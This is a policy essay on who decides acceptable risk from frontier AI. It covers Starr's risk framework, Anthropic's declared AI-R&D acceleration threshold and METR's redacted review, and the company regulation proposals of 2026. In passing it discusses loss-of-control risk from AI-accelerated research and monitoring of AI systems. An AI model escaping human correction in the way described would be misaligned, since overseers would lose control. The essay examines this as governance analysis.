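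The distinction between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it comes from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power, and who helped to invent formal risk analysis. An analyst can find out what might cause harm and estimate the harm's size and likelihood, but how much of that harm people should accept depends on what they value. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with the estimate, and he considered it a mark of an autocratic society for experts to make the decision as well.

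Suppose a company could show that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. That is an average of one extra death a year. Someone who counts only average deaths would release the model if it saved two lives a year in hospitals. Someone else might refuse because they think 10,000 deaths in a single week are far worse than the same number spread over centuries, since a society can absorb gradual losses but can collapse after a sudden one. The two agree on all the facts, so further tests of the model could not settle their disagreement.

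Starr made a similar comparison for smaller harms. Disabling one person for a year causes as many days of disability as disabling 365 people for a day each, but it is worse on a scale that gives weight to individuals. Khlaaf and Myers West report Starr's view that autocratic governments and armies lean toward a scale based on the total effect on society, while democracies mix the two scales. Choosing the mixture is a political decision, just as setting a tax rate is.

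A developer that sets a capability threshold also accepts a risk on behalf of other people. A patient who takes a new drug accepts some danger in the hope of getting better, but the victims of a pathogen that someone made with a chatbot's help may never have used the chatbot, and may live in a country whose government no company consulted. The developer earns the revenue from the release, so it gains more and loses less than most of the people it decides for.

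Technologists can still propose a limit. Starr suggested that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which is comparable to the risks of everyday life. This limit sounds modest to any one person, but it would allow about 34,000 deaths a year if everyone in the United States ran such a risk. Citizens can reasonably expect to be asked whether their country should accept that.

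Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they write that the United States set such limits in the past largely through broad democratic deliberation. Until 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission, a federal agency, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Government authority over a risk does not guarantee much public debate or a disinterested regulator.

Starr's division of labor is also harder to apply to AI than to reactors. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the worst outcomes, so safety policies describe what a model can do instead of how many people it is likely to kill. When OpenAI decided whether Astra could attack "many" well-protected systems, it judged both what the model could do and how much danger was tolerable. This strengthens the critics' case, since even measuring a model involves choices about other people's safety. But it also means that a legislature that took over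 the decision could not simply vote on the engineers' estimate, and would depend on much the same experts to interpret its own law.

### Anthropic declares that it has met its threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of the most important thresholds in its own policy, for AI that speeds up the development of AI. The danger is that each generation of models helps build the next one faster, until people can no longer follow what is happening or correct it. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles.

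In the policy that Zinner quotes, a doubling means two years' worth of progress at the baseline pace in a single year. The baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and the company also considers the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The doubling counts only if AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" all this. Each of these conditions leaves room for judgment, especially the baseline, because it describes a world in which Anthropic had not used its own models.

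Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was accelerating the company's research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and added that it seemed plausible the true figure was higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "about two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

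In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low. They also thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then, although Zinner notes that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned toward thinking it had not. The disagreement was narrow, but if the threshold had been in a statute, the difference between 1.97 and 2 could have decided whether legal duties applied, and a regulator or a court would have had to rule on it.

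METR also carried out a much larger study inside Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

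METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

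The public cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to cut any nonpublic information, and it cut "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

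Anthropic said it wanted to avoid sharing information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, and a public regulator would probably have kept the same material secret. But a regulator would have had a legal right to see the material and the power to act on it, and a legislature could have held the regulator accountable. METR saw the evidence with Anthropic's permission and could then publish only what Anthropic allowed.

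Anthropic made the declaration in a filing to investors. On October 26 it warned in its registration statement that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after the fact. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In a second amendment, on November 10, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current models. The day before, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 with the assessment that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

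Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when. Securities law requires companies to warn investors about risks to their money, so in this case prospective investors had a stronger legal claim to be told than the rest of the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews such filings, but the registration statement carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy or adequacy.

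Anthropic read its own rule more strictly than it had to when it declared early, based on a forecast. Test scores show acceleration only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could have kept waiting for better data. But faster research is also a selling point. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that using AI to build better AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The people who judge whether research has accelerated therefore have duties both to the public, which acceleration endangers, and to shareholders, who benefit from it.

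Anthropic also decides what it must do next. Its policy calls for measures short of a halt, including recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behavior by people and AI systems, pursuing ambitious security research, and systematically testing whether its models behave as intended. It also calls for internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than the bug bounty does, a goal the company had marked as complete five weeks earlier.

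Outside criticism has had some effect on how people see the company's claims, if not on what the company may do. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this kind of risk. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the contrast between Anthropic's rapid progress and its chief executive's calls for a slowdown. The case is therefore strong evidence that a company held the decisions, but weak evidence that public debate had stopped. The debate was worse, however, because people had to argue about the most important evidence without seeing it.

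### Firms argue over how capable AI may become

On November 30, 2026, three weeks after Anthropic's declaration, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, suggested that AI laboratories agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limit would move over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each successive limit. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

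OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that gave every correct continuation a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better predictions give a lower score. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that anyone with the model and an agreed set of texts could calculate.

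Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is easy to manipulate and misses much of what makes a model capable. A limit based on perplexity would also push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, presumably because this training can make a model better at a task without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

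These are good technical arguments, and the companies exchanged them in public, so it would be odd to call this a loss of public debate. But how far machines should be allowed to surpass people is a clear case of a collective choice, and two companies were settling the unit of measurement between them. OpenAI's proposal would make laboratories the parties to the agreement. A government might join or enforce it later, but by then the companies would have framed the question, much as the British transport forecasts framed the question of roads.

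The companies can fairly answer that they asked for limits because they could not impose them alone. Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. This is the same problem as Hay's polluting factory, and the usual solution is a public authority. The critics can therefore cite the exchange as evidence for their remedy as well as their complaint, because two of the leading developers have said that separate private decisions are not enough.

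### What was there to transfer?

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI technologists of "taking over the arbitration of risk determinations", which suggests that someone else made those determinations before. Yet they also write that legislatures and regulators have not agreed on how much risk from AI is tolerable. In 2023 no public body in the United States or Britain set capability thresholds or approved the release of frontier models. If companies made these decisions both before and after the White House ceremony, the voluntary commitments did not transfer the decisions to them.

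This is the most damaging objection to the view, and Furchtgott-Roth and Arner make a sharper version of it in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*. Soon after the ceremony, they noted that no federal laws or regulations covered the use of AI. In their opinion, the administration wanted such rules and planned and coordinated a "voluntary" agreement to make up for their absence. They suspect, without direct evidence, that officials offered concessions to companies that signed and threatened those that might not. If they are even partly right, power moved from companies toward the government in July 2023.

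Critics can reply that "even the decision not to regulate is a legal choice", as Ericson, Carli and colleagues write in *AI Policy for Whom?*. A market without specific rules still depends on property law, contracts and limited liability, which the state maintains. On this view, companies hold the five decisions because public law lets owners do as they like with their models until a rule forbids it. A government that could pass such a rule but accepts a promise instead has therefore chosen to let companies decide.

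The wording of the 2023 commitments gives this reply some support. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* quotes them as remaining in effect until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The parties thus recognized that a government might regulate these matters, and that the promises stood in for those regulations.

Public bodies also had some power at the time. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* points out that the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive and unfair business practices. A company that publicly promises to test its models and does not do so may be deceiving its customers, and the records of its testing could serve as evidence. The promises therefore gave the commission more grounds to act. But the power to punish deception does not cover what a company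 chooses to promise, so the commission could not use it against a company that openly set a reckless threshold and kept to it.

The reply works only where a government knew about the decision, had a realistic way of making it, and accepted a promise instead. Governments could regulate almost anything, so if "could act" meant only that they had the power to regulate, almost every private decision would count as one they had handed over, and there would be nothing special about what AI companies received.

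President Biden met the first condition in July 2023, but only part of the second. He could not pass a statute without Congress, but his administration could use powers it already had. Three months later it did, in an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The promise therefore did not replace public action on test information for long. The order still left companies to decide how much risk was acceptable and whether to stop a release, and it is doubtful that the president could have changed that alone. The British government that co-hosted the Seoul summit had a majority in Parliament and could more easily have passed a law, but none of the 16 original signatories had its headquarters in Britain.

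"Transfer" is therefore too strong a word for most of what happened in 2023. Companies already had the power to make these decisions, and governments confirmed it while asking them to write down how they would use it. Critics can fairly blame governments for that political choice, but this is a different charge from saying that companies took decisions away from the public.

The objection grows weaker every year. In 2023, a minister could plausibly say that nobody yet knew what to test for or where to set a threshold. By the time Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold, governments had three years of published policies and test results to draw on, and the companies themselves had gone to the G7 to propose sharing oversight. The newness of the question no longer justifies leaving such a judgment entirely to the developer.

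## The view that the promises were temporary and led to law

People who hold the stopgap view think voluntary commitments filled the time until legislators could write a law, and helped them write it. They can accept most of what the critics say about who makes the five decisions today, but they disagree with the critics about whether that arrangement was meant to last. In Hay's terms, they think the promises brought a private matter into the public sphere, as a step toward moving it to government.

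### What supporters said at the time

In July 2023 the White House announced the promises along with its plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The companies agreed that the promises would last until regulation replaced them, but nobody set a date. Writing in Tech Policy Press five days later, David Morar and Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute warned that American legislation might take a long time. Until then, they wanted deadlines, independent audits and consequences for companies that did not keep their promises.

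METR, then called ARC Evals, set out a more detailed plan for safety policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticize the policies while the developers learned from following them. Later, regulators could draw on the tested practices and hire the people who had carried them out. METR expected outsiders to want higher standards than the developers had set for themselves.

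Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind safety policies, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that these policies would make effective regulation more likely. They would show regulators what companies already did, which could justify requiring it. They would also build up procedures and experience that many kinds of regulation need, and make serious precautions seem legitimate. Christiano said he would have "significant reservations" if he thought the policies made regulation harder, so his support depended on a prediction that others can check. He had little evidence for that prediction, since he said he was not an expert on policy and relied on his impression that people who knew more broadly agreed.

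Christiano did not think promises would be enough. He estimated that very good policies, well implemented, might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold, but conceded that people could reasonably object to calling private companies "responsible" if they still caused a 1% risk of extinction. Replying to a reader's challenge in the comments on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he said his estimate assumed international regulation, not voluntary action alone.

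Holden Karnofsky (2023), who worked with METR on the idea, wrote in *We're not ready* that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause the general improvement of AI and back the pause with global regulation. He supported safety policies as a compromise because people who thought the danger was remote and people who thought it was close could both agree to stop under certain conditions, and wide agreement would make it easier to pass a well-designed law. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

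Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the same position before governments in November 2023. He called safety policies "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it" in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. He hoped legislators would take the best parts of several companies' policies, rather than copy Anthropic's text, and build testing and auditing regimes with proper oversight.

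Karnofsky explained how a prototype could become law in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). An if-then commitment, the basic rule of a safety policy, requires safeguards Y if a model has capability X. In his example, X is the ability to give a malicious person advice that would give them a substantial chance (say, more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer could then release the model only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

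A regulator could enforce this rule in nearly the same words a company would use to adopt it, which is the format's main attraction for people who see the promises as a stopgap. But a legislature that adopts the format still has to decide who chooses X and Y. If it leaves the choice to each developer, the law will enforce the company's judgment of acceptable risk instead of replacing it.

In September 2024, Karnofsky gave a rough timetable in which companies and other institutions would publish more voluntary commitments for one to two years. Formal standards and outside audits would follow, and regulation might be possible in about two years, once the practices had matured. He wrote that developers should eventually face stricter rules than they would choose for themselves. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published the next month, was more urgent and asked governments to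 act within 18 months. By the end of that period, in April 2026, California and New York had passed laws, but Congress had not.

The states did not follow Karnofsky's order exactly. California legislated in 2025, before outside audits were routine, and Illinois took up mandatory audits afterward. Legislators were evidently willing to act before the practices had matured, at least when asking for disclosure rather than particular safeguards.

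### Would the promises make a law seem unnecessary?

Readers raised this objection almost as soon as the policies appeared. METR wrote that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation "now or in the future", but it revised that paragraph in October 2023 because readers worried that people would think METR was recommending the policies in place of law. One reader replied to Christiano that the policies distracted from efforts to prevent harm and created "a perception of safety" without ensuring it. The reader argued that companies could then lobby governments to enforce a weak framework they had designed themselves, and called this regulatory capture. Others feared that the public would hear "responsible scaling" and conclude that it was safe to keep scaling.

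This is the worry that voluntary action will forestall a law by removing the political pressure for one. Karnofsky acknowledged in 2023 that governments might refrain from regulating, or might simply turn the companies' policies into law when they should do more. He thought the risk was fairly low either way. If there was strong political support for going further than companies wanted, he expected legislators to treat the industry's rules as a minimum. If there was not, he thought it would be a major benefit for industry standards to include conditional pauses.

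Karnofsky's reply assumes that the promises don't change political support, but the objection is that they reduce it. Suppose a legislator would have voted for a strict bill in 2023 but decides, after seeing the promises, that the companies are already dealing with the problem. The promises have then moved the country from Karnofsky's first case to his second. His reply works only if the promises don't reduce political support. Christiano argued that they would increase it by making precautions seem legitimate, but neither man offered evidence in these posts from industries where companies had tried something similar.

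The two sides also differ about how often a legislature can act. If it gets only one chance in a decade, a weak law does lasting damage, and anything that makes a weak law look adequate is dangerous. Christiano's hope for step-by-step improvement assumes that legislators can return to the subject every year or two and build on a weak first law. Karnofsky also argued that it would be wrong to oppose an improvement just because someone might mistake it for sufficient progress. That is a fair answer to critics who would rather have no promises at all, but it does not help predict what a legislature will do.

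### Five ways a promise could lead to a law

Good intentions in 2023 don't prove that the promises worked as intended. The word "prototype" covers at least five mechanisms, each of which should leave different evidence.

A promise can show that a practice is feasible. Legislators hesitate to require what nobody has done, so if promises lead to law this way, the first laws would require what leading companies already do, and sponsors would point to those companies when opponents call the bill unworkable. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, thinks this is roughly what happened. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that a requirement to have something like a safety policy makes up much of the most promising regulation that has passed or come close to passing, but that no jurisdiction has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions.

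Legislators can also learn from a company's failure to meet a commitment. Anthropic put its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons into effect in May 2025 and found them workable at a reasonable cost. But in February 2026 it concluded that the safeguards it had outlined for more dangerous models might be impossible without collective action. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible". A legislator could take this as a reason for government to help with security, or as a reason to leave the requirement out of a law.

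Lawmakers can also take wording from companies' promises. If they did, one would expect a law's definitions to resemble those in earlier policies, especially where a drafter starting from nothing would probably have chosen something else. Anthropic says that the principles behind voluntary standards, including its own, "helped to inform" the laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice. It has an interest in saying so, and the claim is modest. Resemblance would not prove that drafters borrowed from companies, because they could have used METR's list of what a policy should contain, or the Seoul text, without looking at any company's policy. Companies can also take wording from laws. In its 2026 proposals, Anthropic recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's.

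A third mechanism is lower compliance costs. A developer that already employs testers and publishes risk reports pays little extra when a law requires them. If this matters, developers with safety policies should resist such laws less than developers without them, and their remaining objections should be about duties that go beyond current practice. There are signs of this mechanism. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that following its own policy had produced much of the work it needed to meet its voluntary White House commitments. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI originally opposed a California law that it later pushed to toughen. But OpenAI attributes some of its later changes of mind about state bills to the recent jump in what models can do.

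The fourth mechanism is competition. A company that pays for safeguards has a reason to want its rivals to pay too, as Hay's clean factory does. METR built this into its 2023 advice, which said that a developer that felt it had to continue because others were being reckless should first exhaust the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. If competition works this way, the companies with the most expensive safeguards should push hardest for a law, want it to bind their competitors, and push harder as their own costs grow.

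The record fits this view poorly in 2025 and better in 2026. In March 2025, more than a year after adopting a safety policy, OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) reports. That month, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reported that the top companies more widely had moved from "begging for regulation" to emphasizing growth and the race with China. Having a safety policy was therefore not enough to make a company seek a law, and the change of administration in Washington probably mattered more.

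A company at a disadvantage can also take the quicker remedy of weakening its promise. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its implied commitment to pause alone, a change that Karnofsky had led. He argues that companies close behind the leader would see another company's pause as an opportunity. That is a reason both to want a law and not to rely on promises.

Finally, a promise creates a public standard, so people can see when a company breaks it. Christiano expected published policies to become a focal point for debate and pressure. If he was right, critics would quote particular promises when they accuse companies, and legislators would respond with bills aimed at the same failures. This only works if outsiders can detect a breach, and a badly run test leaves no public trace. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether any company was following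 its policy.

Anthropic had hoped its capability thresholds would have a similar effect. When a model crossed one, the company would introduce safeguards and use its evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. It reported in 2026 that this had mostly not worked, because it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show from those tests that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

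This experience has changed what Karnofsky expects. In 2023 he hoped that if companies agreed on what an ambitious safety regime would require, legislators would be more likely to create one. He now places more hope in companies steadily adopting measures that reduce risk without slowing them down, which laws can then require. This is a more realistic but much weaker form of the stopgap view, because laws made this way follow company practice and will seldom stop a company from doing something it badly wants to do.

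### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for a binding law on AI. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time to move to "more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026). He also wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that the company had supported state transparency laws but now considered transparency insufficient.

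Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would apply the rules to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would also have to publish and follow a safety policy, issue a risk report at least every six months, and report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days.

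Each developer would also engage at least one independent evaluator, who would read the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish a review. The evaluator could disagree with the company about the level of risk and say whether the redactions were appropriate. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

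The government could act if a developer skipped these steps, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough time and access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Its remedies could include fines, a ban on deploying further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

Anthropic leaves the design of this power open, listing remedies and restraints that legislators could combine and saying they could start with a lighter version. One restraint would forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If a qualified evaluator with proper access found no significant danger, the agency would then have no grounds to block the model, even if its own experts were alarmed. The third of the five decisions, who judges the result, would pass from the company to an evaluator but not to a public body. Anthropic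 also doesn't say how large a "significant" risk is, and its list of remedies doesn't include halting training.

Amodei filled part of this gap in a September essay. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five companies' proposals and describes Anthropic's as including an international standards body that could control pauses or slowdowns in model releases. Anthropic's proposal also raises the possibility of an agreement with China, modeled on the US-Soviet SALT arms talks, to slow AI self-improvement.

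OpenAI published its Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI eight days before Anthropic's framework. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress to pass a law before it adjourned. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) concedes much of the critics' case. He writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and that AI's growing part in AI research demands more than voluntary commitments. OpenAI wants common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports and shared ways of measuring progress toward AI that improves itself. Like Anthropic, it would limit the rules to a few well-funded laboratories.

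Lehane also wants governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. These standards would cover training, unlike the remedies Anthropic lists, but he does not name a body that could enforce a stop. Pielemeier and colleagues find the same gap in OpenAI's wider agenda, which would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal body, the government's main tester but leaves open whether it could halt a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposed evaluator cannot block deployment. It adds that most of what the scheme needs to work does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

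Stanciuc lists a mandatory alignment check before deployment among OpenAI's requests to Congress. But Lehane's text describes it as a check that OpenAI itself introduced for Astra before using the model more widely inside the company, and a company can drop its own check at any time.

### Rules that companies can live with

Stanciuc suspects that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI's recent history gives some support to this. In 2025 it wanted federal preemption, a federal rule that would override state laws on the same matter. By July 2026, Lehane (2026) was praising "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Under this approach, states pass similar laws that prepare the way for a national standard. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* calls this a backup plan for an industry whose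 push for friendly federal legislation was foundering, and says the aim is state laws "that the industry can live with". Gizmodo's *OpenAI wants to rewrite its Washington playbook with reverse federalism strategy* accuses AI companies of trying to "work the refs".

The more plausible form of this suspicion is that both companies want the law to match what they already do. Anthropic had promised in February to publish risk reports every three to six months, so a legal duty to publish one every six months would require almost nothing new of it, while letting it present itself as a supporter of regulation. The more familiar suspicion, that large companies want expensive rules because small competitors cannot afford them, does not fit these proposals well, since both companies would exempt small developers.

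The companies have also supported some stricter rules. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's approach, which includes mandatory outside audits that California and New York did not require. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Politico he was pleasantly surprised by the endorsement. Anthropic's proposal would let a government block its products, and the company opposes federal preemption unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as its own framework. These positions are hard to explain as an attempt to get the weakest possible rules. But they are easier to take while Congress has passed nothing, so the companies' behavior when a particular bill is close to passing will be better evidence of what they want.

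A law that companies helped to write out of self-interest would still have some value, because a legislature can tighten it later. But its content matters, especially the thresholds and who chooses them.

The companies are still making promises. In the same post that asks Congress for mandatory rules, Lehane proposes that laboratories develop industry standards now, "with or without government support", starting with how they monitor their models. He says these standards would complement a law, not replace it. METR, Anthropic and Karnofsky said much the same about the first safety policies three years earlier.

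## The view that private rule-making is the right arrangement

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their promises as steps toward a law. Other people doubt that conventional legislation should be the goal, and think private bodies should keep writing most of the detailed rules for frontier AI. Some prefer plain self-regulation and see little wrong with companies making the decisions. Others want supervised self-regulation, in which an industry or private body makes rules under the authority of a government that can correct it. This second group shares some of the critics' worries, but thinks government supervision is enough to address them.

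### Self-regulation as such

The simplest argument for private rule-making is that it is fast. The Center for Data Innovation's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments* (2023) welcomed the White House promises because governments and companies can write and refine "soft law" much faster than legislation. This is true, but companies can weaken a promise just as quickly. Anthropic, for example, needed no one's vote to give up its implied commitment to pause unilaterally.

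The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the Joint Commitment of September 2026 with reservations. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but added that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

Londoño does not oppose all legislation. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) accepts that a federal statute could help consumers and industry, as long as it overrides state laws and spares companies a costly patchwork of rules. Londoño also criticizes the White House's voluntary testing framework. The Cato Institute's *Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won't Reassure Anyone* quotes Londoño's complaint that the White House set it up without asking what it was supposed to achieve.

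Londoño's greater worry is official power without rules. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) argues that policymakers have moved quickly to restrain AI companies, while the government's power to punish those companies has few clear limits and could threaten constitutionally protected expression. Events in 2026 gave this worry some basis. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable a newly released model, Fable 5, and how the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. Although a public body made these decisions, voters had no more say in them than in a company's choice of threshold.

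Meta comes closest among the large developers to rejecting outside control over releases. Pielemeier and colleagues report that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes review before release and thinks even a month's delay could cost the United States its lead. Meta would instead lend the government technical staff and partly trained models during training. Officials would learn a good deal, but Meta would still decide what to release.

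These positions rest on a more general argument that critics compare real companies with an ideal government. Kidd (2022), in *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections*, observes that people often use the failures of markets to justify regulation, but less often use the failures of regulation to justify removing it. Kidd places industry self-regulation between the two and considers it imperfect as well. Its advantage relates to what Austrian school economists call the knowledge problem. The facts that a regulator needs are scattered among many people and keep changing, so a central authority cannot gather them all. An industry has this problem less severely because its members already know much of what an official would have to find out.

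*Robust Political Economy and the Priority of Markets* responds to the common objection that markets work well only under idealized conditions. It argues that the best arguments for markets do not depend on such conditions, and that ideal theory should have little role in judging political and economic systems. The Daily Economy's *Private Governance, Not State Capacity* uses the term "nation-state fallacy" for the belief that nobody will deal with a society-wide problem if government does not.

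The argument applies to some critics. Khlaaf and Myers West, for example, credit American democracy with more deliberation over nuclear risk than the Atomic Energy Commission's record supports. But comparing real governments with ideal companies is the same mistake. The argument is also weaker for frontier AI than for most products. Customers can stop buying a product they dislike, which corrects many mistakes without a regulator, but this does not protect victims who were never customers. Developers' better knowledge of their models also does not settle Starr's question of how much danger to accept.

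Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* raises a question that libertarians dispute, which is whether governance can ever be entirely private or whether private governance grows only "in the shadow of public governance." Stock exchanges once governed themselves entirely, and anyone who disliked an exchange's rules could set up a rival. People who favor supervised self-regulation think private governance needs public governance behind it, and they have worked out several ways to arrange this.

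### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic first published their plan in 2019. The current version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), starts from two problems. The first, which Hadfield and Clark call the technical deficit, is that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones fast enough. Governments have therefore relied on standards that industry helps to write. This creates the second problem, a democratic deficit, because many of the choices involved are about values, such as how much risk to accept for more efficiency, and the people making them do not answer to voters.

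Their solution divides the work in four steps:

1. A government decides what outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as how often banks approve fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private firms apply for licenses to act as regulators. To get one, a firm has to show that its methods achieve the government's outcome.
3. The government requires the companies it wants to regulate to buy the services of a licensed regulator. They can choose which one, but they cannot go without.
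4. The government audits the private regulators and sets rules to keep them honest and competing with one another.

A private regulator of banks might write rules and penalize violations, as a public agency would. It might also build software that automatically samples each bank's transactions and checks how its AI systems perform. Hadfield and Clark think governments are unlikely to build tools like this, but expect competition to lead private regulators to invest in them. A private regulator could also work in many countries at once, with a license from each, so countries would not need to agree on a single standard.

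The plan addresses the democratic deficit by having government make the first of the five decisions, how much risk is acceptable. Private firms decide only how to reach that goal. This resembles Starr's division between estimating a risk and accepting it, except that a regulator, rather than the company that wants to sell the product, estimates the risk.

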